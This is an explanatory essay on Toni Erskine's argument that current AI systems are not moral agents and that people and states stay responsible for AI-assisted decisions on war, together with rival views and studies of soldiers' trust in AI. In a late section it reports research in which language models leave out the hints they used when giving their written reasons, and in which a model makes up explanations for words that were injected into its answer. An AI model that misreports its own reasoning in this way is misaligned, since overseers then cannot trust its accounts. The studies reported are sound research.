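# Toni Erskine on whether AI systems can be moral agents or bear responsibility

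## Who Toni Erskine is and what she means by a moral agent

Toni Erskine is Professor of International Politics at the Australian National University in Canberra. Her work combines international relations and moral philosophy, and most of it concerns who, or what, can bear responsibility in world politics. In recent years she has extended this work to artificial intelligence. She argues that no existing AI system is a moral agent, meaning an entity that can deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on them, and that can therefore hold duties and deserve blame. The people and organisations that use AI systems remain responsible for what those systems help to bring about. She argues this most forcefully about the decision to go to war.

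Erskine wrote about the moral agency of states before she turned to machines. In *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), she argued that a call to protect the environment or rescue distant strangers means little until someone works out who is able to answer it. She then edited *Can Institutions Have Responsibilities?* (2004), a book on whether states, transnational corporations, the UN and NATO can bear duties and blame as people do. In *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls* (2010), she considered how anyone could punish a state without punishing the people in it. Her Australian National University profile lists among her research interests the moral agency of organisations, the effect of AI on war, and the prospect of machines as moral agents, and notes in brackets that she is sceptical of this last idea.

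Erskine's work on AI grew into a project that the Australian Department of Defence funded from 2022 to 2025. She led it and convened its two workshops, in June 2023 and July 2024, with Steven E. Miller of Harvard. Senior officials from four Australian departments discussed the draft recommendations at a roundtable, though the authors alone are responsible for the final text. In the resulting policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Erskine lists four "complications" that the researchers expected AI to bring to decisions on war: it may displace human judgement, people may accept its outputs without question, nobody may be able to see how it reached them, and it may alter chains of command. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks had earlier described on Lawfare an article she wrote with Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray, which the three believed was the first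 on AI and the resort to force. Erskine's main addition is the theory of responsibility.

### Duty, blame and the threshold

"Responsible" has two senses in that theory. A state can be responsible for not attacking its neighbour, meaning that it has a duty, or responsible for the deaths after it has attacked, meaning that it deserves blame. In *AI and the future of IR* (IR is the academic discipline of International Relations), Erskine (2024) holds that either judgement is coherent only when directed at a moral agent. People state duties and lay blame to guide and censure conduct, and neither can work on something that cannot grasp a requirement and act on it, such as a river that floods a farm.

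The word "moral" is not a compliment here. A war criminal is a moral agent, and that is why blaming one makes sense.

To qualify as a moral agent, an entity must be able to deliberate, to understand what it is doing and the likely consequences, to evaluate its own reasons for choosing one course over another, and to act on the result. Erskine usually shortens this to deliberation, reflexivity and action. Toddlers and dogs act with a purpose, but on this account they don't bear duties. Being human is therefore not enough to make something a moral agent, and Erskine also argues that it is not necessary.

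For that step she draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose *Who Can Endeavour Peace?* first appeared in 1986. O'Neill pointed out that human beings have limited rationality, understanding, independence and power to act, and are not especially unified, yet everyone treats them as the model of a moral agent. The standard must therefore be fairly modest, and an organisation does not fail it merely because it has similar limits.

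Meeting the threshold for moral agency settles only whether duty and blame can apply to something at all. Blaming an agent for a particular act also requires a shared norm against that act (Erskine takes broad agreement on some norms as given and leaves their source to others). The agent must also have had the specific competence and the freedom to do otherwise. Her examples of missing freedom are a soldier who shoots a civilian on orders, with a gun to her own head, and a weak, dependent state that cannot talk its neighbour out of attacking a vulnerable population. Both are still moral agents, but their lack of freedom excuses them. Something below the threshold needs no excuse because blame cannot apply to it. Erskine finds that machines fall below the threshold because they lack reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise one's own guiding rules. Removing the human who must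 approve each shot therefore gives a weapon more freedom of action without bringing it any closer to being a moral agent.

### How an organisation can qualify

Some organisations clear the same bar, and Erskine's term for them is institutional moral agents. They have five features:

- a corporate identity, which is more than the identities of the members added together;
- a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a policy that some or all of its members do not hold, and that lets the group evaluate its reasons;
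- mechanisms that turn the group's decisions into action;
- an identity over time;
- a conception of itself as a unit.

Britain, for example, will outlast all its current citizens, and it is still bound by treaties that long-dead ministers signed. Its ministries and armed forces carry out what its government decides, and it votes at the UN in its own name.

The argument depends mostly on the decision-making structure, which is also the hardest feature to picture. Suppose three ministers have agreed to go to war only if the cause is just and they have exhausted every peaceful means.

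| | Is the cause just? | Is war the last resort? | Go to war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | yes | yes | yes |
| Minister B | yes | no | no |
| Minister C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the cabinet votes on each condition and follows the results, it goes to war, although two of the three ministers think it should not. If it votes directly on war, it stays at peace but contradicts its findings on the conditions. The philosopher Philip Pettit has emphasized cases like this. A group that wants its judgements to be consistent will sometimes have to adopt a position that most of its members reject, and that position is hard to describe as merely the members' own.

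Erskine's argument also requires organisations to be able to reflect. She says they do this through what she calls institutional learning, in which an organisation reviews what it did, measures that against its own values or other people's expectations, and changes its rules. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq War is a fair example. It concluded in 2016 that the government had chosen war before peaceful options ran out, and officials then changed how the state makes decisions on national security.

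Most states pass this test, as do transnational corporations and non-governmental organisations. Bodies such as the UN pass only some of the time, because their commitment to the sovereignty of member states can stop them from acting as a single body. Collapsed states fail, as does the G7, which has no formal structure for making collective decisions. In *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls*, Erskine says that the type of decision-making structure makes no difference to whether a state is a moral agent, so a dictatorship can also have duties and deserve blame.

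Most of this account builds on earlier work, as Erskine acknowledges. She takes the modest standard from O'Neill, who also argued that institutions can respond to ethical reasoning. Her criterion about decision-making was inspired by Peter French, who defended the "moral personhood" of corporations in the 1980s. Pettit's work on which structures make a group an agent also shaped that criterion, though Erskine's version is less demanding than his. O'Neill and Pettit both took part in the Cambridge workshop where she presented an early version of the AI argument in September 2017.

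### The individualist objection

Many philosophers think that only individuals can be responsible. To them, "Britain is to blame" is shorthand for a long list of ministers, officials and officers, each to blame for something in particular. Erskine conceded in 2010 that her own view was uncommon in philosophical work on groups, and Pettit, who holds a similar view, had called it a "minority position" in 2007. Larry May takes an intermediate position. He ascribes collective action and responsibility to individuals in groups and takes account of the relations among them, but he doesn't treat the group as a further agent. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), if nations and corporations lack an inner life or an enduring self, Kantians will regard them as quasi-moral agents at best, although such groups might still qualify in some weaker sense.

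Erskine replies that waging war is necessarily a corporate act. A president gives an order, a general plans, and a soldier fires, but none of them wages war alone. An account that mentions only individuals therefore leaves something out, and blaming only them for a war of aggression is incomplete or misplaced. Each individual is still responsible for their own part.

This works better as a point about description than about blame. May could accept nearly all of it, because his account already includes the relations between president, general and soldier. The three ministers are a harder case for the individualist. If each of them judged honestly and the procedure still produced an unjust war, the individualist has to blame either whoever designed the procedure or nobody. Most real wars are different, though, because usually some people wanted them.

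States can also be held responsible without Erskine's theory. Fleming (2017), in *Moral Agents and Legal Persons*, contrasts the "agential" theory, on which states are responsible because they are moral agents much like human beings, with a "functional" theory, on which they are responsible as legal persons that act through individuals. The functional theory does not require a state to reflect on anything. If it is enough to explain state responsibility, Erskine loses a precedent she relies on, because organisations are her evidence that a moral agent need not be human. Her verdict on present-day AI would still hold, since someone who doubts that states can be moral agents is unlikely to accept that current AI systems are.

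### Agents that are not patients

Moral agents, which have duties, differ from moral patients, to which others owe duties for their own sake. Erskine bases moral patient status on vulnerability to pain and suffering, but acknowledges that other philosophers base it on other things. Babies and many animals are moral patients without being moral agents. Organisations can be moral agents, but they are not moral patients because they feel nothing, so their value lies only in what they do for others.

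This puts her at odds with two older positions. Kant held that moral agents and moral patients are the same beings. Others, following Bentham, allow that something can be a patient without being an agent, but not an agent without being a patient. French, whose work she draws on heavily, disagrees with her about corporations, and the international relations scholar Adam Lerner has argued that states are conscious. If Lerner is right, and a conscious state can also suffer, then states would count as moral patients after all by Erskine's criterion.

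Erskine holds that a state has no moral right to exist for its own sake. Its people do have rights, so those who fight an aggressor state must still try to spare its population. The same concern complicates punishing a state. *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls* compares jailing a murderer's relatives to get at the murderer, which is plainly wrong, with jailing the murderer knowing that the relatives will suffer, which may be acceptable if the harm is proportionate. Erskine guessed that conventional economic sanctions resemble the first case and that "smart" sanctions come closer to the second.

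### The rules of war and the two ways in for AI

The duties Erskine has in mind come mostly from the just war tradition, a body of principles that thinkers have debated for centuries and that states have partly written into international law. One branch, *jus ad bellum*, governs the decision to start a war. There must be a just cause, chiefly self-defence; war must be the last resort; the harm must not outweigh the good; and there must be a reasonable chance of success. The UN Charter likewise forbids states to use force against one another, with an explicit exception for self-defence against armed attack. The other branch, *jus in bello*, governs the fighting. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and keep the harm they do in proportion. Traditionally the first set of duties falls mainly on states and the second on soldiers, so Erskine needs an account of responsibility that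 covers both.

Most debate about military AI has concerned its use in fighting, through autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways AI could enter the earlier decision to go to war. One is automated self-defence, where a system works out and carries out a response that itself amounts to going to war. Uncrewed vessels or aircraft from two countries might react to each other and escalate, or a system might respond to a cyber attack before any person has decided to. The other is decision support, where software predicts, diagnoses or recommends, but people make the final decision.

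The software is appealing because the rules on starting a war call for so many forecasts. Whether war is a last resort depends on what the alternatives would achieve, and proportionality depends on harm that has not happened yet. Erskine and Miller cite reported trials in which a security consultancy, Rhombus Power, and contractors working with American special forces used machine learning to anticipate attacks. They add that AI already feeds into such decisions indirectly, through intelligence analysis. From this they conclude that more direct use is "imminent and inevitable". The trials make more direct use likely, but its inevitability is Erskine and Miller's own prediction.

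Erskine worries that AI decision support will lead to misplaced responsibility, in which leaders treat the software as though it could carry part of the burden for them. Decision support can look safer than automated decision-making because a person still decides. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recalls the reassuring example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computerised warning of an American missile launch, judged it false and did not alert his superiors. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That rules out automated launch decisions for those weapons, but it does not change warning systems like Petrov's.

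## Why Erskine says AI systems are not moral agents, and the case against her

Erskine regards it as uncontroversial that today's AI systems are not moral agents. She still thinks the claim needs a defence, because people will find it harder to judge as the technology improves. Her defence comes down to five steps:

1. Most states and many companies are moral agents, although no organisation is conscious or feels anything. Moral agency therefore requires neither consciousness nor emotion, and a machine that lacks both could still qualify in principle.
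2. A machine can deserve blame only for acts that are its own. For that, it must have been able to choose otherwise and must have acted on its own reasons.
3. A machine has its own reasons only if it can evaluate and revise the rules its makers gave it.
4. No existing machine can do that.
5. The plans and preferences that guide existing machines therefore remain those of their engineers, programmers and operators, and the machines cannot hold duties or deserve blame.

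Erskine thinks a machine would need much more than what engineers usually call autonomy to be a moral agent. The Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. According to the US Navy, it can autonomously search for a target, evaluate it, track it, fire, and assess whether it scored a kill. Erskine considers this autonomy only in a very weak sense. It is merely reactive, because the gun responds to what its radar picks up under rules it cannot question. The ship's captain has reflexive autonomy, and could decide that the rule for what counts as a threat was a bad one and change it.

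Erskine would call a machine with reflexive autonomy a "synthetic moral agent". She avoids "artificial moral agent", the phrase many writers use, partly because it could suggest that the agent is fake and partly because people and organisations are somewhat artificial too. A judge, for example, has powers that nobody is born with. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could ever exist, and Erskine takes no side.

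Her 2024 article mostly asserts that existing machines fail the test, but the later article with Miller gives more of a reason. Erskine and Miller hold that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only predict which symbol is likely to come next in a series. The models may seem to deliberate, understand what they are conveying and reflect critically on themselves, but on this view they do none of these things. They also make things up all the time, even when the result happens to be true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more guarded claim that current models lack moral competence if it requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

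The argument from prediction doesn't rule out deliberation, because a low-level description of a system can be true alongside a richer one. A neuron only fires or stays quiet, yet brains deliberate. Developers also no longer train models only to predict text but also reward them for correct answers. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so "sometimes happens to be true" is a poor description of what they produce. But this skill doesn't meet Erskine's test, since a system can be very good at reaching goals without being able to question them.

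### The case for machine moral agency

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two broad camps in this debate. One holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle have the capacities for moral agency. The other holds that current systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. Erskine partly agrees with both, since she accepts the possibility in principle but denies that current systems are moral agents, though not because they lack consciousness.

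In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they called "mind-less morality". An agent, in their sense, responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

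Whether something counts as an agent depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, roughly the set of features that an observer chooses to track. For example, a spam filter that learns from the messages people delete is adaptable to someone who sees only its verdicts, since its rules change from week to week, but not to someone who reads the code and sees that the learning procedure stays the same.

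The filter changes its own rules without the evaluation Erskine requires. It changes them because users deleted some messages, and it does not evaluate whether blocking those messages was right. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, asked whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. By Erskine's test, no amount of self-rewriting would be enough on its own.

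Much of this dispute is about what "moral agent" means. Floridi and Sanders apply the term to artificial agents without requiring them to be responsible for anything, while Erskine reserves it for agents that can bear responsibility. Floridi and Sanders's usage lets people call a program's conduct bad without first finding someone to blame, but it also invites them to blame the program.

Christian List is a more serious opponent, because he shares Erskine's view of organisations and takes it further. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that an organisation is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. If so, a responsible company is already an example of AI responsibility. He argues that to be held responsible, any entity must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have access to the information those judgements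 need, and control its choices. He wants such entities to be "conversable", a word he borrows from Pettit, so that people can challenge them with moral reasons and get reasons back.

List's conditions are less demanding than Erskine's because none of them requires a system to revise its own basic rules. List did not claim in 2021 that any AI system met them. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Chatbots have since become much better at answering a moral objection and changing a recommendation in response. But List's conditions also require a system's moral judgement to govern what it then does, and a fluent answer doesn't show that it will.

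List's later paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024, revised in 2025), bears on the demand that a machine be able to choose otherwise. He defines an entity as having free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and does what it does because of those beliefs and goals. He looks for evidence of this in how people can best explain the entity's behavior. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because a plain rule linking each position to a move explains its behavior equally well. A system might qualify if it were so complex that people could make sense of it only by citing what it represents and what it is trying to achieve. Deterministic code wouldn't rule this out, because a description in terms of goals can still leave several options open even if the code fixes every step, and List holds that choice exists at the level of that description.

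List acknowledges that this is only a partial defence of machine moral agency. Responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought, so animals may have free will in his sense without being responsible for anything.

Keshet (2026) rejects the whole approach in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. A language model typically assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software then picks one partly at random. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice. List could agree, since he doesn't think unpredictability has anything to do with free will, but he and Keshet disagree about meaning. Keshet holds that responsibility requires states that are about something in their own right, and that a model's outputs get their meaning only from elsewhere. Keshet also argues that the model does not own its outputs as commitments and that reasons do not guide them.

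Erskine can welcome that conclusion, but its premises threaten her view that states are moral agents, because a state's intentions may well have no meaning apart from what its officials give them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they are not sentient. Véliz's argument also supports Erskine's conclusion about machines, but it is an even bigger problem for Erskine's view of states. If moral agency requires sentience, states are not moral agents either, and Erskine can no longer blame a state for an unjust war.

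### Whether the test is fair to machines

If a machine's values are not its own because someone else put them there, the same seems to follow for people, who do not choose their first values but get them from parents, schools and luck. Courts still hold adults responsible, and List points out that a judge does not require a defendant to have controlled the whole process that formed their character. He also compares a system's designers to parents, who do much to make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

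Erskine can reply that her test concerns whether an agent can revise its values, not where it got them. Someone who grew up with a prejudice can come to recognise it and drop it. The difficulty is how much revision she requires. She writes that a machine must be able to alter its plans and preferences "independently" and revise the code and algorithms it started with. If this requirement is taken literally, people fail it too. Nobody can rewire their brain at will, and people criticise one of their values using other values that they also picked up somewhere. A literal reading would also clash with the modest standard that Erskine takes from O'Neill. It is fairer to require only that an agent can use some of its standards to judge its other standards, and then act on the result. But on that reading it is much less obvious that every current system fails, and Erskine would need evidence about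 particular systems.

Organisations may also be too weak a precedent for her argument. When Britain reviewed its decision to invade Iraq, conscious people read the documents, questioned the witnesses and wrote the conclusions. The example shows that an organisation can reflect without being conscious as a whole, but not that something with no conscious parts could reflect. Erskine stresses that organisations have human parts, and borrows Max Weber's phrase "living machine" to describe organisations.

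List considers this objection and replies that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the organisation as a whole can respond to reasons, and that a machine could do the same by other means. He may be right, but this is an assumption about machines, and the example of organisations cannot prove it. He also accepts that the two cases differ, because people make up an organisation, whereas they typically only design an AI system and set it running. If the analogy fails, Erskine's verdict on current AI becomes easier to defend, but she loses her reason for thinking that a future machine could be a moral agent without consciousness.

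### What current models can report and revise

Erskine describes algorithms as a static snapshot of the social world that produced them, and therefore as inherently conservative. She draws on a remark by O'Neill that institutions and shared ideas cannot extend the capacities of artificial intelligences as they extend human ones. Both claims fit the AI agents of 2026 badly, because an agent may search today's news, take on a role in a company, keep notes across a long task and accept corrections from colleagues. "Snapshot" still fits the underlying model, since the numbers inside it usually stay fixed between rounds of training.

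Such an agent can even write itself a rule, for instance to ask before deleting files, and follow it the next day. The Phalanx cannot do this. But following such a rule still falls short of reflexive autonomy if the agent adopted it only to serve a goal that its developer or user had set.

To evaluate its own reasons, a system would need some access to them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with few false alarms. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant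 to say it. The model usually answered that it had not. When Lindsey had also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation.

A model's stated reasons can also leave out what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

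People misreport their reasons too, and developers have since replaced all these models. Lindsey's results count against the claim that self-reflection in language models is pure imitation, because some of the reports depended on what was happening inside the model. But they don't show that a model can judge one of its reasons to be bad and stop acting on it, which Erskine's test requires.

Anthropic's approach to training raises the question of whose values a model has. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic says this is because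 current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

Explaining a value to a model may help it deal with cases that nobody foresaw. But Anthropic chose the values, wrote the explanations and decided which aims come first, so by Erskine's test the values are still the company's. A conscientious soldier also defers to civilian control, so a model's deference to oversight does not settle whether it is a moral agent. But the soldier could examine the case for civilian control, reject it and act on that conclusion, and a training document cannot establish that a model could do the same.

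Developers may not want AI systems to have reflexive autonomy. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has aimed to design military robots that are both autonomous and certain to respect the laws of war. Erskine thinks this aim comes close to incoherence, because a robot with reflexive autonomy could decide to break its programmed rules.

### If a machine did qualify

Erskine worries that people will one day build a genuine synthetic moral agent and expect it to behave like a human one. This too would be misplaced responsibility, because people would be assigning the agent duties that its kind could not carry out.

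Her example is restraint in war. A machine without emotions would not hate the enemy, so it might commit fewer atrocities out of rage. But it would also lack the sympathy for the enemy that has done much to restrain soldiers. Erskine expects that it would also stand outside the social life that gives norms much of their force, and would not want others to recognise it as a decent member of the community. Soldiers may spare prisoners partly in the hope that the other side will reciprocate, but a machine that cannot suffer would gain nothing from rules that limit suffering. Such a machine could meet every condition for moral agency and still have no reason to show restraint.

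Some of this is guesswork about a machine nobody has built. Today's models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about mercy and the laws of war, so a successor might know the norms very well, though it would not necessarily care about them.

The point about reciprocity also depends on Erskine's claim that a synthetic moral agent would not be a moral patient, so nobody would owe it restraint in return. She describes a mine-clearing robot, built like a stick insect, that lost a leg with each mine it set off and kept dragging itself forward. Its engineer was delighted, but the colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane. For Erskine, this shows how readily people see suffering where there is none. Her footnotes name Erica Neely and John Danaher as philosophers who strongly disagree with her about moral patients. Danaher holds that a robot deserves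 moral consideration if it consistently behaves like beings that already receive it. List allows that a conscious AI system might have a claim to stronger moral status, but calls the prospect very hypothetical.

Erskine's claim is also stronger than her argument supports. The example of organisations shows at most that a moral agent need not be conscious, and it gives no reason to think that a machine moral agent would lack consciousness. If such a machine were conscious and could suffer, human soldiers would owe it restraint, and it would then have the self-interested reason to show restraint that Erskine expects it to lack.

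## Where Erskine places responsibility: people, states and international organisations

If no machine can yet hold duties, any restraint in war has to come from people and organisations. Erskine calls them "moral agents of restraint". To count as one, an entity must be a moral agent with some role or influence in starting or fighting a war. She expects different things of each, depending on its powers and role.

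| Moral agent of restraint | What Erskine expects |
|---|---|
| Soldiers | Spare civilians and keep harm in proportion |
| Commanding officers | Also make sure that the people under them know and follow the rules |
| Most adult citizens of liberal democracies | Vote for governments they trust not to wage unjust wars, and protest if one does |
| Political leaders | Meet a higher standard, because they have secret intelligence, great influence and control of the weapons |
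| Most states | Go to war only if the just war conditions hold, and press others not to wage wars of aggression |
| The UN, NATO and the African Union, when they can act as single bodies | Use force only in collective self-defence, or to protect people once peaceful options have run out |

Erskine follows the political philosopher Michael Walzer, among others, in holding that citizens must speak out and hold their governments to account, even though few of them are ever involved in decisions about war. She thinks a state does much the same, arguably with more effect, when it urges its neighbour not to attack.

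Collapsed states and informal groups such as the G7 are missing from the table because they are not themselves moral agents. A "coalition of the willing", a group of states that join forces for one war without forming an organisation, is not one either. In these cases, responsibility falls on the people and organisations that make up the group. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that means the United States, Britain and the other states that took part, along with their leaders and officials. In a collapsed state, it means individuals, and perhaps an armed faction with a settled command structure, if the faction meets Erskine's five conditions for an organisation.

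Erskine thinks people often ignore this point, for instance when they call on the "international community" to stop a massacre. The phrase seems to refer to someone who could act but doesn't, which leaves governments that could do something free to do nothing. She fears that AI will become a more convincing excuse of the same kind.

### How responsibility gets misplaced

In Erskine's account, an AI system's output seems authoritative because the system works faster than any human and its users often can't tell how it reached an answer or when it is likely to fail. Users then accept the output through what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Finally, they start to see the system as making the decision and themselves as carrying out instructions.

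By then she may feel that the machine is responsible instead of her, or that she is less responsible because the machine shares the responsibility. Erskine compares the second feeling to what the political scientist Michael Barnett calls "democratizing blame", where guilty parties name so many others that their own share becomes trivial. But a general who blames other generals at least names people who can bear blame, whereas if he blames software, nobody takes on the share he gives up.

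In 2006, before today's AI, the engineer Mary Cummings warned that decision-support systems could become a "moral buffer", letting people distance themselves ethically from their own actions. Erskine and Miller think that chatbots make the problem worse, because leaders may defer more readily to a system that seems to deliberate, and may feel "off the moral hook". In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements that opened their models to US government agencies for national security work.

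Erskine considers this a more immediate danger than machines escaping human control. In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), she argues that existing systems threaten to make people feel they are no longer the ones deciding. Some scholars object to treating such systems as tools. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026) describes them as active participants in how decisions develop. Erskine can accept much of that, since her worry is that they change how people decide, and a system can influence every stage of a decision without being able to hold a duty.

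Her main example from the battlefield is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun turret. It was tested in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have imported it. The turret can find, track and shoot a target on its own, but the version Erskine describes will not fire until an operator types a password into a nearby computer and then gives a manual command. This safeguard does little if the operator approves whatever the turret selects. The operator would still be responsible for the shot, even if it no longer felt like their decision.

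Before the operator decides, the turret broadcasts a warning in Korean: "Turn back. Turn back, or we'll shoot!" Erskine likes the "we" because it reminds the operator that she is part of the decision. She adds that "Stop or my human counterpart will decide to shoot!" would be more accurate, if unwieldy. But "we" could also have the opposite effect, because it makes the gun sound like a partner in the shooting, and Erskine objects to people treating machines as partners who can share the blame. Only a test with operators could show which effect the word has on them.

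### Why sharing a task does not reduce anyone's share

The first of Erskine's two claims about what people owe when they act with others is that responsibility does not shrink when several agents deliberately bring about something that none of them could have done alone. Suppose two officers must each turn a key to launch a missile. Each is as responsible for the launch as if one key had been enough, and requiring a third key would not change that. So even someone who wrongly believes that an AI system is a moral agent has no reason to feel less responsible for what they do with it.

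This doesn't mean that everyone involved is equally to blame. The officer who planned the launch may deserve more blame than one who joined in reluctantly, but the difference depends on what each of them did and knew, not on how many people took part.

Second, she claims that responsibility can grow. O'Neill observed that a role can extend what a person is able to do and foresee, and Erskine thinks AI tools can do the same for soldiers and states. If a soldier can identify targets better with AI, people should expect better decisions from her. Likewise, a state that uses software to judge whether a war would be permissible should face higher expectations than one without it.

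That claim also implies, though Erskine doesn't stress it, that a commander may be wrong to refuse AI that would help spare more civilians. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who prefers a familiar but less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". Filler agrees with Erskine that humans remain fully responsible. But the argument for expecting more of people who use AI works only if the AI improves what they can do, and critics reply that we can fairly expect less of someone using an opaque system.

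### Do soldiers defer to AI?

Erskine's view of who is responsible doesn't depend on psychology, since an operator who feels blameless may still be to blame. But her warning about misplaced responsibility depends on how people respond to AI. They would seldom make this mistake if they didn't defer to AI or feel relieved of responsibility by it.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy, and each rated their trust in nine invented versions of it. In this conjoint experiment, Lushenko randomly varied nine features to measure how much each affected their trust. These included the technology's purpose and precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated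 it.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers also trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, when humans kept some control, and when international rules governed it. Lushenko concludes that the findings contradict earlier claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines.

The officers clearly distinguished between better and worse systems. But they were rating descriptions, and someone who rates systems sensibly in a survey may still follow a bad recommendation in a crisis. Average trust was above the midpoint of the scale even for the least precise systems. The scenario also concerned technology in a war that had already begun, so it is weak evidence of how leaders would treat advice on starting one.

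One of Lushenko's predictions is closer to Erskine's concern. Lushenko expected officers to prefer international regulation, and suggested that such regulation might also help to "diffuse accountability" for unintended harm such as civilian deaths. The officers did prefer it, but their trust ratings can't show whether diffusing accountability was the reason.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol in a simulation. Each cadet watched 12 short video clips in which a stranger appeared, and could click to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after the cadet had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

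The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference. In one set of clips, the object in the stranger's hands mattered most. Cadets were much more likely to make the wrong choice when the stranger carried a camera than a rifle, and accurate labels did not significantly reduce these mistakes.

This counts against the idea that people automatically accept a computer's output. However, the researchers had told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and 81 participants could easily be too few to detect a modest effect. The cadets could also see the scene for themselves. A leader who reads a forecast that a neighbour will invade next month has no comparable scene to check it against, so leaders may be more tempted to defer than the cadets were.

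A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found active distrust. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants showed "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's recommendation, which was strongest when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Adding features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

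Those results are hard to reconcile with reports about how Israeli forces have used such software. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, quoted a passage from the paper about Lavender. This system identified more than 37,000 targets early in the Gaza campaign, and according to the reports the paper cites, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. Time pressure and orders from above could also explain the difference, since either could lead a sceptical soldier to approve nearly every suggestion.

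The three studies are evidence against a simple version of automation bias, in which soldiers trust AI because it is AI. They provide much less evidence about Erskine's final step, because they measured trust and choices, which don't show how responsible someone feels. People can follow a recommendation and still feel fully responsible for the result, or distrust a system, use it anyway, and blame it when things go wrong. Lushenko cites earlier research suggesting that people tend to blame machines for mistakes made in joint work, but also expects leaders who adopted a machine's advice in a failed war to face consequences, from censure to removal from office.

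The experiments did not test organisations either, which matter most to Erskine when the decision is whether to go to war. She sees no reason to think that organisations are less prone to automation bias than individuals. One possible reason is that a cabinet can include a sceptic whose job is to ask awkward questions. But cabinet members can also let a figure on a slide settle an argument when none of them wants to take responsibility for the decision.

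AI can also weaken restraint when people don't defer to it. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions reports that decision-support systems played a central role in US and Israeli operations against Iran. It considers how such systems let armed forces find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. An officer might check every target carefully and still approve far more strikes than before.

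### Predicted permissibility

A leader could accept full responsibility for going to war and still let AI distort the decision, a risk Erskine calls "predicted permissibility". Reasonable advisers will often differ on whether a war meets the rules, but a machine's forecast can make one of several defensible answers look like the only one. Leaders may still sincerely believe that war needs a just cause, but gradually come to treat a confident forecast as enough to meet that requirement.

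The danger is greatest when a state wants to strike first because it expects an attack. Some states and lawyers think the law allows this in limited cases, and a forecast may then provide much of the justification. The American trial in Afghanistan reportedly produced a model that predicted insurgent attacks with 70 per cent accuracy. But insurgents there attacked often, which gave the model many examples to learn from. Invasions of one state by another are rare, which makes even a good forecasting system misleading.

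Suppose a state goes through 1,000 tense episodes with its neighbour, and in 10 of them the neighbour is about to invade. A system warns of 9 of these invasions and raises a false alarm in a tenth of the other 990 episodes. It therefore produces 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. A leader who has heard that the system is "90 per cent accurate" might treat an alarm as near proof, although the chance of an invasion after an alarm is only one in twelve.

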